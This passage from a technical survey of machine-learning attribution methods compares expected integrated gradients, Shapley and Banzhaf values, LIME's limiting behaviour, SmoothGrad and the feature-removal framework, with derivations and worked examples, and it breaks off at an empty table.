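The attributions therefore explain how the prediction differs from the average prediction. If the prediction equals the average, they add up to zero, even though individual features may have large positive and negative attributions.

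The direct way to compute this is expensive, because each baseline needs its own integral. Erion and colleagues merge the two averages into one and call the method expected gradients:

$$\mathrm{EIG}_i(x)=\mathbb E_{X,\alpha}\left[(x_i-X_i)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(X+\alpha(x-X)\big)\right],$$

with $\alpha$ uniform between 0 and 1. To draw one sample, pick a training example, pick a random point on the line from it to $x$, and compute a single gradient there. With a limited number of samples, the sum rule holds only approximately.

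Erion et al. wanted expected gradients to be fast enough to use during training, where they penalised the network for undesirable attributions, such as very different values for neighbouring pixels. One sample per training example was enough at each step, because the errors average out over many steps. Earlier work had found that penalising IG itself could make training up to 30 times slower. GradientSHAP uses the same sampling idea. Sarpong and Commey list GradientSHAP with IG and DeepLIFT among the methods whose results depend on the reference. Averaging doesn't remove that dependence, because the user still has to choose the distribution of baselines.

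Erion and colleagues compared expected gradients with ordinary IG on 18 benchmark scores, using synthetic data with correlated features. Expected gradients did better on 17 of them, though never by more than about 7%. They report a p-value of $7.2\times10^{-5}$, but their test treats the 18 scores as independent even though they all come from the same synthetic data. The result is better evidence of a small improvement on that dataset than of a general advantage.

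### Why expected IG matches the Shapley value to second order

One can average Shapley values in the same way. Let absent features take their values from a random baseline, and define the value function as the average output:

$$v(S)=\mathbb E\big[f(x_S;\,X_{N\setminus S})\big].$$

This is a marginal expectation, meaning that the draw does not depend on the values of the present features. The Shapley value is linear in $v$, so the resulting attributions are the average of the Baseline Shapley attributions over the same baselines. They add up to $f(x)-\mathbb E[f(X)]$.

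Idé and Abe prove that this Shapley value and expected IG have the same expansion up to second order. They expand $f$ around the input $x$, which stays fixed while the baseline varies. Let $f_i$ and $f_{ik}$ be the first and second derivatives of $f$ at $x$, and let $\Delta_i=x_i-X_i$, which is now random.

1. Expand the output when the features in a set $A$ are absent. Only those features move away from $x$, so

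$$f(x_{N\setminus A};X_A)\approx f(x)-\sum_{j\in A}f_j\Delta_j+\tfrac12\sum_{j,k\in A}f_{jk}\Delta_j\Delta_k.$$

2. Find the marginal contribution of feature $i$. Suppose the features in $S$ are already present and those in $R$ will still be absent after $i$ switches on. Subtract the expansion for $R\cup\{i\}$ from the one for $R$. Everything that doesn't involve $i$ cancels, which leaves

$$v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\approx f_i\,\mathbb E[\Delta_i]-\tfrac12f_{ii}\,\mathbb E[\Delta_i^2]-\sum_{k\in R}f_{ik}\,\mathbb E[\Delta_i\Delta_k].$$

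3. Count how often each pair appears. The first two terms are the same for every $S$, but the pair $(i,k)$ appears only if $k$ is still absent when $i$ switches on. Of the $\binom{n-1}{a}$ sets of size $a$ that can precede $i$, $\binom{n-2}{a}$ leave out $k$, which is a fraction $(n-1-a)/(n-1)$. The Shapley value gives every size from 0 to $n-1$ equal weight, and the average of these fractions is 1/2. In terms of orderings, $k$ comes after $i$ exactly half the time.

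4. Put the pieces together. Each pair now has a factor of 1/2, and so does the term with $f_{ii}$, so a single sum over all $k$ covers both:

$$\phi_i\approx f_i\,\mathbb E[\Delta_i]-\tfrac12\sum_{k=1}^nf_{ik}\,\mathbb E[\Delta_i\Delta_k].$$

5. Expand IG in the same way. At the point $X+\alpha(x-X)$, the slope for feature $i$ is approximately $f_i-(1-\alpha)\sum_kf_{ik}\Delta_k$. The average of $1-\alpha$ over the line is 1/2. Multiplying by $\Delta_i$ and averaging over baselines gives the same expression as in step 4.

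The factor of 1/2 is the share of orderings in which $k$ comes after $i$ for the Shapley value, and the average fraction of the line that remains for IG. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) had already found that, at second order, IG gives each feature half of every term it shares with another feature.

If $f$ is quadratic, the series stops at second order and the two methods agree exactly. For example, suppose $f=x_1x_2$, the input is $(3,2)$, and the baselines $(0,0)$ and $(2,2)$ are equally likely. The output at the input is 6 and the average output over the baselines is 2, so the attributions must add up to 4.

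- For expected IG, the baseline $(0,0)$ gives 3 to each feature. From $(2,2)$ only $x_1$ changes, so it gets the full increase of 2. The averages are $(2.5,1.5)$.
- For the Shapley value, $v(\varnothing)=2$, $v(\{1\})=3$, $v(\{2\})=2$ and $v(\{1,2\})=6$. The marginal contributions of $x_1$ are 1 and 4, which average 2.5, and those of $x_2$ are 0 and 3, which average 1.5.

Idé and Abe believe their theorem is the first direct link between the Shapley value and IG. However, the quadratic case already follows from Sun and Sundararajan's 2011 result. A quadratic function is a sum of one-feature functions and products of two different features, so IG equals Baseline Shapley for every baseline, and their averages are equal too. Idé and Abe add the explicit formula, which also applies as an approximation to models that aren't quadratic. They derived it while studying how to explain anomalous predictions,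 and they also relate LIME to the derivative of IG.

Goldwasser and Hooker (2023), in *Stabilizing Estimates of Shapley Values with Control Variates*, derived the same formula for the Shapley value separately. They write it with the means $\mu_i$ and covariances of the features:

$$\phi_i\approx f_i\,(x_i-\mu_i)-\tfrac12\sum_{k=1}^nf_{ik}\big[(x_i-\mu_i)(x_k-\mu_k)+\mathrm{Cov}(X_i,X_k)\big].$$

So, to second order, nothing else about the data affects either method. The covariances are also why averaging over baselines differs from using the average baseline. In the example, the mean baseline is $(1,1)$, and IG from that point gives $(3,2)$ instead of $(2.5,1.5)$. Each feature's attribution differs by 0.5, which is half the covariance of 1. The values of the absent features must all come from the same data point, because drawing each one independently would remove the covariances between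 different features.

### The wrong name for the value function

Idé and Abe's formulas average over the marginal distribution of the absent features, although they say that they use the conditional-expectation Shapley value, which fills in absent features with values that are likely given the present ones. The theorem is true only for the marginal version. Step 2 of the proof uses the same averages $\mathbb E[\Delta_i]$ and $\mathbb E[\Delta_i\Delta_k]$ for every set $S$, whereas conditional averages change with the features in $S$.

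The conditional Shapley value can differ from expected IG even on a linear model. With the same two data points, $(0,0)$ and $(2,2)$, the model $f=x_1$ outputs 2 at the input $(2,2)$ and 1 on average. Expected IG and the marginal Shapley value both give $(1,0)$, because the model ignores $x_2$. The conditional Shapley value also uses the fact that $x_2=2$ implies $x_1=2$ in this data, so $v(\{2\})=2$. Whichever feature comes first in the ordering gets the full increase of 1, so averaging over the two orderings gives $(1/2,1/2)$.

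Goldwasser and Hooker derive the general first-order formula for normally distributed features. If the features are correlated, feature $i$'s attribution also includes the slopes of other features, with weights that depend on the covariances. When the features are independent, the attribution reduces to $f_i(x_i-\mu_i)$, the same first-order term as in the marginal version.

### Where the agreement ends

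The two methods generally separate at third order, and the rules for dividing single terms show how. Both divide a product of three different features into equal thirds. They differ on products like $\Delta_i^2\Delta_k$, of which IG gives 2/3 to feature $i$ and Baseline Shapley gives 1/2. The coefficient of this product in the Taylor series is $f_{iik}/2$, so the third-order difference between the methods is

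$$\mathrm{EIG}_i-\phi_i\approx\frac1{12}\sum_{k\ne i}\Big(f_{iik}\,\mathbb E[\Delta_i^2\Delta_k]-f_{ikk}\,\mathbb E[\Delta_i\Delta_k^2]\Big).$$

For cubic models this is exact. With the same input $(3,2)$ and the same two baselines, $(0,0)$ and $(2,2)$, raising the power of $x_1$ in the model from 1 to 2 is enough to separate the methods:

| Model | Expected IG | Shapley value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
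| $x_1x_2$ | (2.5, 1.5) | (2.5, 1.5) | 4 |
| $x_1^2x_2$ | (11, 3) | (9.5, 4.5) | 14 |

The formula gives the difference of 1.5 directly. Here $f_{112}=2$, $f_{122}=0$ and $\mathbb E[\Delta_1^2\Delta_2]=9$, so $2\times9/12=1.5$.

Third-order terms don't always cause a disagreement, because the terms in the sum can cancel or average to zero over the baselines.

Idé and Abe title their theorem "Equivalence of SV to EIG", but they prove only that the two methods share a second-order approximation. That approximation is reliable when the changes $\Delta_i$ are small, but expected IG draws its baselines from the whole data distribution, so many of them are far from $x$. If the model curves strongly over such distances, both methods can be far from the approximation and from each other. This matters when IG is used as a faster substitute for the Shapley value, as in *Model free variable importance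 for high dimensional data*, which uses it when there are too many features for an exact computation.

Experiments by Goldwasser and Hooker give indirect evidence of how well a quadratic approximation describes trained models. Their method, ControlSHAP, uses the second-order formula to reduce the random error in sampled Shapley values. It estimates the Shapley values of the model and of its quadratic approximation from the same random sets of features. The formula gives the exact values for the approximation, so the user can calculate the error in its sampled values and use that error to correct the estimate for the model. With the best correction, the variance falls by a fraction equal to the squared correlation between the two estimates, so the method works well only if the approximation behaves like the model.

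They tested this on five datasets, with 40 inputs each and 50 repeated estimates per input. With the marginal value function and Kernel SHAP as the sampling method, the variance for the five most important features fell by these percentages:

| Model | Simulated | Bank marketing | Breast cancer | Census income | German credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 24 | 84 | 87 | 3 | 94 |
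| Neural network | 22 | 25 | 86 | −1 | 80 |
| Random forest | 37 | 4 | 14 | 7 | 14 |

The quadratic approximation was very useful for the neural networks trained on the breast cancer and German credit data, but useless for the one trained on census data. Goldwasser and Hooker suspect that steep gradients and curvature make the approximation poor for some networks. For random forests, which have no useful derivatives, they estimated slopes and curvature from large steps, typically one standard deviation of the feature, and the gains were mostly small.

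These percentages don't measure the gap between expected IG and the Shapley value. The two methods can agree on a model that is far from quadratic, such as an additive one. A low correlation can also come from derivatives that describe the model only very close to $x$. But where the reduction is small, the second-order theorem gives little reason to expect the methods to agree on that model.

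## What LIME converges to: Banzhaf values, gradients and sums of integrated gradients

That theorem does not cover LIME, because LIME has no single formula to expand. Its coefficients come from a regression on random perturbations, so they vary from run to run and depend on how the user perturbs the input and weights the samples. To compare LIME with the other methods, we need the values its coefficients approach as the number of samples grows. With on/off masks and equal weights, these limits are Banzhaf values, which are closely related to Shapley values. With continuous noise, they are averaged gradients.

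### The limit for on/off masks

Garreau and Mardaoui prove that, for any bounded model, LIME's unpenalised coefficients for the patches of an image converge to fixed values as the number of samples grows. Their bound on the number of samples grows with $n^7e^{4/\nu^2}$, where $\nu$ is the bandwidth. At the default $\nu=0.25$, the exponential factor alone is about $6\times10^{27}$, so the bound is too large to help in choosing a sample size. In their experiments on simple models, the coefficients from the default 1,000 samples were close to the predicted values.

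The general formula for the limit is complicated because the weights enter it in several places. If the bandwidth is very large, all masks weigh the same and the formula becomes

$$\beta_j=2\big(\mathbb E[f\mid z_j=1]-\mathbb E[f]\big),$$

where the averages run over random masks. Patch $j$ is on in half of the masks, so $\mathbb E[f]$ lies halfway between the average output with $j$ on and the average output with $j$ off. The limit is therefore the difference between those two averages:

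$$\beta_j=\mathbb E[f\mid z_j=1]-\mathbb E[f\mid z_j=0].$$

This is expected because, with equal weights, the switches are independent, like coin flips. Each coefficient is therefore the same as in a regression on that switch alone, and the slope on a single on/off variable is the difference between the two group means.

### The Banzhaf value

Now pair every mask that has feature $i$ on with the mask that differs from it only in feature $i$. The difference in output within a pair is a marginal contribution, and there are $2^{n-1}$ pairs, so the limit equals

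$$B_i=\frac1{2^{n-1}}\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big].$$

This is the Banzhaf value, named after John Banzhaf, who proposed it in 1965 as a measure of voting power. It gives every set of other features the same weight, whereas the Shapley value gives each set size the same total weight. With ten features, the empty set has a weight of 1/512 in the Banzhaf value and 1/10 in the Shapley value. The Banzhaf value depends mostly on medium-sized sets because there are more of them.

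In *Kernel Banzhaf* (2024), Liu, Witter and colleagues prove by matrix algebra that the equal-weight regression returns Banzhaf values for any value function. They say they know of no earlier work on this regression, and that a 1992 result by Peter Hammer and Ron Holzman covers only games whose outputs are 0 or 1 and never fall when a member joins. Garreau and Mardaoui's 2021 formula gives the same coefficients, though they don't connect it with Banzhaf values.

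The Banzhaf value satisfies the dummy rule, symmetry and linearity, but not the sum rule. *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* classifies both it and the Shapley value as semivalues. Semivalues satisfy the same three rules and never give a negative share to a feature that never lowers the output, but they don't have to add up to any particular total.

### A model that needs three features together

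The Banzhaf and Shapley values differ for $v=z_1z_2z_3$, which is 1 when all three features are on and 0 otherwise. Turning on feature 1 changes $v$ only if features 2 and 3 are both on, which is true in one of the four possible combinations of those two features. Feature 1's Banzhaf value is therefore 1/4. Its Shapley value is 1/3, because it comes last in a third of the orderings.

The equal-weight regression line passes through the average output, 1/8, when every switch is at its average of 1/2. With three slopes of 1/4 this gives

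$$g(z)=-\tfrac14+\tfrac14(z_1+z_2+z_3).$$

At the full input, the line returns 1/2 and the model returns 1. At the baseline, the line returns −1/4 and the model returns 0. The three coefficients sum to the line's rise of 3/4, not the model's rise of 1.

The shortfall grows quickly with the number of features that must be present together. If there are $p$ of them, each has a Banzhaf value of $1/2^{p-1}$, so five features together get 5/16 of the output and ten get about 2%. Garreau and Mardaoui found this pattern with a model that detects a fixed shape in an image. If the shape extends over $p$ patches, each gets a coefficient of about $1/2^{p-1}$. They describe this as an even division of the importance, but with three or more patches the coefficients add up to less than the full output. The coefficients also depend on where the segmentation algorithm draws its borders. If a few pixels of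 the shape fall in a neighbouring patch, the original patch's coefficient halves, and the neighbour's is equally large.

### What the default weights change

LIME's default weights favour masks that keep most of the input. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) examines the whole range of bandwidths, from those wide enough to make the weights flat, which gives the Banzhaf value, to extremely narrow ones. It finds numerically that LIME becomes occlusion at the narrow end.

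The paper does not prove the narrow case, but there is a short argument for it. A linear function with $n+1$ coefficients can exactly fit the outputs at the full mask and the $n$ masks with one feature off. As the bandwidth shrinks, the weights of all other masks become negligible even relative to the weights of these, so the best fit approaches that function. Each of its slopes is the drop in output from switching off the corresponding feature.

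For the model $z_1z_2z_3$, with no penalty, the weights have a large effect:

| Weights | Each coefficient | Sum | Line at the full input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat (Banzhaf value) | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Default for images, $\nu=0.25$ | 0.55 | 1.64 | 0.76 |
| Extremely narrow (occlusion) | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Shapley kernel | 0.33 | 1 | 1 |

The default result changes with the number of features, even if the model ignores the extra ones. LIME measures distance by the share of features that are on, so switching off one feature of 60 barely affects a mask's weight. Almost all random masks of 60 features have about half of them on, so their weights are nearly equal. For the model $z_1z_2z_3$ on an image with 60 patches, the default weights give each of the three features a coefficient of about 0.26, close to the Banzhaf value. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* also finds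 LIME's defaults close to the Banzhaf value with 10 to 25 features, although its image kernel is about 1.4 times as wide as the one Garreau and Mardaoui describe.

With few features, the default weights can break the dummy rule, under which a feature the model ignores gets zero. If we add an ignored third feature to $z_1z_2$, it gets 0.008, and the coefficients of the other two fall from 0.999 to 0.77 each, even though the model hasn't changed. This supports Sarpong and Commey, who treat the choice of neighbourhood as a modelling assumption rather than a matter of geometry.

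### Biased coins

A different distance makes the weights much easier to interpret. Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, analyse a kernel that depends on the number of features switched off, $\pi(z)=e^{-(\text{number off})/\sigma^2}$. Each absent feature multiplies the weight by the same factor. Weighting fair coin flips this way is therefore equivalent to flipping biased coins and giving all samples equal weight. Each feature stays on with probability

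$$q=\frac1{1+e^{-1/\sigma^2}}.$$

The switches are still independent, so without a penalty each coefficient is again a difference between two averages. It is feature $i$'s expected marginal contribution when every other feature is present with probability $q$, which is the slope of Owen's extension at the point $q$ on the diagonal. The Shapley value is the average of that slope over all $q$ from 0 to 1, so it is also the average of these LIME limits. For $z_1z_2z_3$ the limit is $q^2$, which is 1/4 for a fair coin, and its average over $q$ is the Shapley value, 1/3. The dummy rule also holds at every $q$.

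Tan and colleagues use the equivalence to explain why LIME is unstable. At $\sigma=0.25$ and with 20 features, a mask with half of them off has a weight of about $10^{-70}$. Nearly all samples then have almost no effect on the fit, and the penalty pushes the coefficients towards zero. On 100 ImageNet photographs, the top 20 patches from different random seeds overlapped by only about 0.4 (1 means identical lists), even with over 2,000 samples. Sampling with biased coins gave stable lists with 200 to 400 samples.

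The instability that Tan and colleagues describe occurs with a far narrower kernel than the one in Garreau and Mardaoui's account, where the default distance gives a half-masked image a weight of 0.5. At $\sigma=0.25$, Tan and colleagues' formula also keeps each feature on with probability 0.9999999, so 400 samples of an image with 60 patches would almost certainly leave every patch on. Identical images produce the same coefficients with every seed, so stability at that width doesn't show that the explanation is good. The comparison is more informative at larger $\sigma$, where plain LIME also becomes more stable.

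### Reasons to want a Banzhaf value

The Banzhaf value is less sensitive than the Shapley value to noise in the model's outputs. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* treats the outputs on all masks as one vector and bounds how much the attributions can move when this vector changes. With ten features, they move by at most 0.06 times the length of the change for the Banzhaf value, 0.45 times for the Shapley value and 3.3 times for occlusion. No other semivalue does better than Banzhaf on this measure. The advantage disappears if we know only that no output changes by more than $\delta$, and the paper's bound is then $2\sqrt n\,\delta$ for all three.

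Regression also estimates Banzhaf values efficiently. Liu and colleagues sample masks uniformly, add each mask's complement and run ordinary least squares. On a crime dataset with 101 features and 20 queries per feature, the median relative squared error was 0.0008, compared with 0.0123 for sampling each value separately and 0.0547 for a method that reuses samples across features. Results on the other seven datasets were similar. Their error guarantee has the same form as the one for Leverage SHAP, so interactions make Banzhaf values harder to estimate too.

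Users who want to see interactions can fit a polynomial instead of a linear model. *SPEX* (2025) describes the Faith-Banzhaf index, which is the best polynomial fit of a chosen degree with equal weights, and its counterpart Faith-Shap, which uses the Shapley kernel.

### Continuous noise and the averaged gradient

LIME converges to something quite different if the user adds noise to the features instead of switching them on and off. The coefficients approach the gradient as the noise shrinks to zero, but in practice the noise has a nonzero width. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) worked out what the coefficients converge to at any width in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*. Their variant, C-LIME, draws points $a$ from a normal distribution centred on $x$, queries the model on each, and fits a linear function of the features by least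 squares, with no weights and no penalty.

They prove that C-LIME has the same limit as SmoothGrad, a method from 2017 that averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the input. Researchers designed SmoothGrad because the gradient of a neural network can fluctuate sharply between neighbouring points. The proof uses Stein's lemma, a fact about normal distributions. For independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every feature, it goes as follows:

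1. The features of $a$ are independent, so the least-squares slope for feature $i$ is $w_i=\mathrm{Cov}(a_i,f(a))/\sigma^2$.
2. The normal density $p$ satisfies $\partial p/\partial a_i=-(a_i-x_i)\,p/\sigma^2$. Therefore
$$\mathrm{Cov}(a_i,f(a))=\int(a_i-x_i)f(a)p(a)\,da=-\sigma^2\int f(a)\frac{\partial p}{\partial a_i}\,da.$$
3. Integrating by parts moves the derivative from $p$ to $f$ and gives $\sigma^2\int\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_i}\,p\,da$. This step is Stein's lemma.
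4. Dividing by $\sigma^2$ leaves
$$w_i=\mathbb E\left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(a)\right],$$
which is SmoothGrad.

The function $1-\max(0,1-x)$ shows the effect of the noise width. Its slope is 1 below $x=1$ and 0 above, so the plain gradient at $x=2$ is zero. With $\sigma=1$, about 16% of the noisy points around $x=2$ fall below 1, where the slope is 1, so SmoothGrad and C-LIME both approach 0.16. This value is still an average slope and not the feature's contribution, which is 1 because the output rises by 1 between the baseline $x=0$ and the input.

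Agarwal and colleagues require $f$ to have a derivative almost everywhere, which is too weak a condition for the theorem. A step function that jumps from 0 to 1 at zero meets the condition, but its derivative is zero wherever it exists, so SmoothGrad returns zero. C-LIME at $x=0$ with $\sigma=1$ returns about 0.40, because points to the right of the jump have higher outputs. Integration by parts fails across a jump, so the theorem needs a function without jumps, such as a ReLU network. C-LIME returns the slope of the smoothed model $\mathbb E[f(a)]$ whether or not $f$ has jumps.

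### How far the theorem extends to LIME in practice

LIME is still equivalent to SmoothGrad when its weights fall off as a normal curve around $x$, because the product of two normal curves with the same centre is a narrower normal curve. Weighted LIME is therefore SmoothGrad with less noise added to the input. For a linear model, the width makes no difference. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) proves that LIME recovers such a model's coefficients despite its weights and penalty.

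Adding $\lambda$ times the sum of squared coefficients to the average error per sample multiplies every slope by $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+\lambda)$. LIME's default penalty has weight 1 against the total error, so $\lambda$ is one divided by the number of samples and goes to zero as that number grows. With 1,000 samples and $\sigma=0.1$, the penalty still shrinks the slopes by about 9%.

The theorem doesn't apply to the default software for tables, because that software first sorts each numerical feature into bins. Garreau and Ulrike von Luxburg's earlier paper, *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020), derives the limit for this version. With a wide kernel, a feature's coefficient depends on the model's average output when the feature falls into the same bin as the explained input. This limit is closer to the one for masks than to a gradient, because a value is either in that bin or not.

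Agarwal and colleagues tested the equivalence of SmoothGrad and C-LIME on small neural networks trained on simulated data, the accounts of Polish companies and records of online shopping. The distance between the two explanations shrank as the number of perturbations grew, and about 100 were enough on all three datasets. SmoothGrad converged faster than C-LIME, which makes sense because each gradient measures the slopes directly, while C-LIME's regression estimates them from outputs.

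They also prove that neither explanation can change abruptly between nearby inputs. They state that if the gradient of $f$ is never longer than $G$, moving the input by a distance $d$ changes the explanation by at most $Gd/(2\sigma)$. This bound is too small, because for $f(x)=|x|$, where $G=1$, SmoothGrad changes by about $0.8\,d/\sigma$ near zero. The proof drops a factor of 2 in the definition of the distance between two distributions, and restoring it gives a correct bound of $Gd/\sigma$. Wider noise still makes the explanation steadier, but the explanation then describes a larger neighbourhood.

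### LIME as the derivative of integrated gradients

Idé and Abe connect the same variant of LIME with IG. In the limit where it returns the gradient, they prove that

$$\mathrm{LIME}_i(x)=\lim_{x'\to x}\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{IG}_i(x\mid x')}{\partial x_i}.$$

To see why, differentiate the definition of IG while keeping the baseline fixed:

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{IG}_i}{\partial x_i}=\int_0^1\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha+(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\alpha\,\frac{\partial^2f}{\partial x_i^2}\,d\alpha,$$

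with both derivatives taken at $x'+\alpha(x-x')$. As the baseline approaches the input, the second term vanishes and the average slope in the first becomes the slope at $x$. For $f=x_1x_2$ at $(3,2)$, the derivative of $\mathrm{IG}_1$ is $(x_2+x'_2)/2$. With baseline $(0,0)$ it is 1, with $(2.9,1.9)$ it is 1.95, and in the limit it is 2, which is the slope for $x_1$.

Their theorem also covers expected IG, with baselines drawn from a normal distribution centred on the input whose variance $\eta$ goes to zero. The user has to fix the distribution around the current input, differentiate, and only then let $\eta$ shrink. If the distribution moves with the input during the differentiation, the derivative goes to zero instead. A simple example is $f(x)=x^2$ with a single baseline. If the baseline stays at $x'$, then IG is $x^2-x'^2$ and its derivative is $2x$. If the baseline moves with $x$ at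 a fixed distance $h$, then IG is $x^2-(x-h)^2=2xh-h^2$ and its derivative is $2h$, which goes to zero as $h$ shrinks. Idé and Abe write the distribution as depending on the input, but their calculation differentiates only the IG inside the average, which amounts to holding the distribution fixed.

Both sides of the theorem equal the gradient at $x$, and so does the same limit for Baseline Shapley, so the result isn't specific to IG, despite the theorem's wording. When the baseline is close to the input, each marginal contribution of feature $i$ changes with $x_i$ at almost exactly the slope at $x$. The theorem therefore doesn't show that LIME's coefficients resemble IG's attributions for an ordinary, distant baseline.

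### Sums of integrated gradients over patches

LIME with masks does compute contributions, and for images Garreau and Mardaoui found a direct connection with IG. They replace the model by a linear function whose slope for each pixel is the average gradient on the line from the masked-out image $x'$ to the original. On a linear model, LIME's coefficient for a patch is the sum, over its pixels, of slope times change. The slopes here are averages over the line, so slope times change is the pixel's IG attribution:

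$$\beta_j\approx\sum_{u\in\text{patch }j}\mathrm{IG}_u.$$

The derivation has no error bound, and the images LIME queries don't lie on that line. Most have about half of their patches masked. On ImageNet, Tan and colleagues measured their distance from the original image at roughly 0.7 times the length of the original image vector.

The formula is still exact when the output is a sum of functions that each depend on a single patch. LIME then gives each patch the full change in its own function, and by the sum rule, the IG attributions of the pixels in that patch add up to the same amount. This holds however the pixels within a patch interact, so the two methods can differ only when patches interact with each other.

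In 2021 Garreau and Mardaoui tested the approximation on 1,000 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten categories, and 1,000 from the test set of the 2017 ImageNet challenge. For each image they made one list of the patches with the highest positive scores under LIME and another for summed IG. They used 20 gradient evaluations for IG and the same replacement image for both methods. They measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of patches on both lists divided by the number on at least one.

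| Images | Network | Layers | Top 5 | Top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | One hidden layer | 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-style | 4 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-style | 8 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-style | 12 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| ImageNet | MobileNetV2 | 88 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| ImageNet | DenseNet121 | 121 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| ImageNet | InceptionV3 | 159 | 0.35 | 0.36 |

With 60 patches, two random lists of five have an expected Jaccard index of about 0.05, so even the lowest result is well above chance. An index of 0.35 means the lists typically share two or three of their five patches. For lists of ten, Garreau and Mardaoui put the chance level at 0.06, but it is closer to 0.09.

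The overlap falls as networks get deeper, though the largest drop, from 0.71 to 0.43, coincides with the switch to larger and more varied photographs. The evidence on depth is clearer within CIFAR-10, where the overlap falls by 0.10 from 4 to 12 layers even though the number of parameters also falls, from about 1 million to 550,000. Some of the disagreement on the large networks may come from LIME's sampling noise. The study compares only which patches rank highest, and Garreau and Mardaoui say that the coefficients differ considerably. A user could therefore use summed IG to guess quickly which patches LIME would highlight, with 20 gradients instead of 1,000 queries, but not to compute LIME's coefficients.

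The formula doesn't imply that LIME matches gradients in general. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) derives LIME's limit for an attention-based text model, where LIME replaces masked words with a placeholder for unknown words. A word's coefficient is close to zero if its attention-weighted value is similar to the placeholder's, even if the word's attention weight is large. The paper finds that gradient-based explanations of the same model are quite different. LIME uses the placeholder as a baseline, while a gradient at the input has no baseline.

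### Why the links fail for tree ensembles

Every link between LIME and gradients requires the output to change continuously, but the gradients of a tree ensemble are zero wherever they exist. On the earlier model with thresholds at 0.3 and 0.6, SmoothGrad and IG both give each feature zero. LIME's masks move the features across the thresholds, so the outputs at the corners are those of $z_1z_2$, and weighting the masks equally gives coefficients of $(1/2,1/2)$. Summed IG therefore does not approximate LIME on such a model, even if it seems to do so well on a neural network.

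C-LIME gives useful results on trees only if the noise is wide enough to reach a threshold. If the tree has a single jump of 1 at distance 1 from the input, C-LIME's slope is 0.24 with $\sigma=1$, 0.11 with $\sigma=0.5$, and practically zero with $\sigma=0.1$. Idé and Abe's limit still holds away from the thresholds, but only because both sides are zero.

The link with the Banzhaf value still holds because it depends only on the model's outputs on the masks. For tree models, a user can find the Banzhaf values that LIME converges to without random sampling. Liu and colleagues point to an efficient algorithm that computes them exactly for trees, and they use it to check their own estimates.

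## General frameworks that contain these methods

The links so far connect two or three methods at a time. A general framework is meant to cover many methods with a single recipe that has a few open settings, with each method corresponding to one choice of settings. Lundberg and Lee's additive class and Deng and colleagues' Taylor account are frameworks of this kind. Of two broader frameworks, one treats attribution as removing features and the other treats it as fitting a simple model near the input. Rewriting known methods in a common notation is usually easy, so a framework is more valuable if it also leads to a new theorem or a testable prediction.

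### Removing features

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, describe 26 methods by three choices:

1. How to remove features, for example by setting them to zero or by averaging over a distribution of values.
2. Which behaviour of the model to study. This can be the prediction, the model's error on one example, or its average error on a dataset.
3. How to summarise the effects of removing different sets of features.

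The first two choices produce a value function $v(S)$, and the third turns its $2^n$ values into one number per feature. Any combination of the three choices gives a method.

| Method | How it removes features | Behaviour | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME for images | Default values, such as grey pixels | Prediction | Weighted linear fit |
| LIME for tables | Random draws from other values of the feature | Prediction | Weighted linear fit |
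| SHAP | Conditional or marginal expectation | Prediction | Shapley value |
| Kernel SHAP | Marginal expectation | Prediction | Shapley value |
| LossSHAP | Conditional expectation | Error on one example | Shapley value |
| Occlusion | Zeros | Prediction | Drop from removing one feature |

Kernel SHAP's regression doesn't appear in its row because Covert and colleagues separate what a method computes from how it estimates the result.

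The framework exposes a flaw in LIME for tables. To remove a feature, LIME draws a value from any bin except the one that contains the feature's actual value, so the output still depends on the actual value. Suppose a feature has four equally likely bins and the model returns 1 when the feature is in the top bin and 0 otherwise. If the actual value is in the top bin, the average output after removal is 0. If it is in the bottom bin, the average is 1/3. A removal rule that ignored the actual value would give the same average in both cases, such as 1/4 if it drew from all four bins equally.

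IG is not among the 26 methods. In *GRALIS*, Fanale (2026) counts IG among the methods that the framework covers, but Covert and colleagues list it with methods that use infinitesimal changes to the input. With a single baseline, $v$ contains only the outputs at the corners of the box, which don't determine IG. For example, the earlier function $x_1^2x_2-x_1x_2^2$ is zero at every corner but has nonzero IG attributions. IG fits the framework only where it equals Baseline Shapley, or as the limit in which each feature is split into many small steps that can be removed separately.

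### New results from the removal framework

Covert and colleagues show that LIME's regression without a penalty can return the Shapley value, the Banzhaf value, occlusion or the effect of adding each feature alone to the baseline, depending on the weights. It returns the last of these if only the empty mask and the masks with one feature on have weight. Covert and colleagues present all but the Shapley result as new observations about LIME. Their Banzhaf result predates the 2024 proof by Liu and colleagues.

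Covert and colleagues also prove a uniqueness theorem about removing features. Suppose $f(x)$ estimates the probability of an outcome given all the features. The estimates for smaller sets of features can obey the laws of probability under a chosen data distribution only if they are conditional expectations of $f$. For example, the probability of default given only an applicant's income must be the average of the model's estimates over the debts of people with that income. The proof is essentially the law of total probability. The theorem doesn't determine which data distribution to choose, and they count even a single baseline as consistent with a distribution concentrated on that point.

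The framework also makes a prediction about how researchers evaluate explanations. Many tests remove the features that an explanation ranks highest and measure how much the model's output or error changes. Such a test has to choose a removal rule of its own, so it should favour explanations that use the same rule. Covert and colleagues checked this on 100 handwritten digits. They compared two sets of Shapley values for a network's error. One set replaced removed pixels with zeros. The other used a surrogate, a second network trained to reproduce the first one's predictions from partial images. The table gives the network's average error as the top-ranked pixels are removed, where a higher number means a better ranking:

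| Explanation | Test replaces pixels with zeros | Test uses the surrogate |
|---|---|---|
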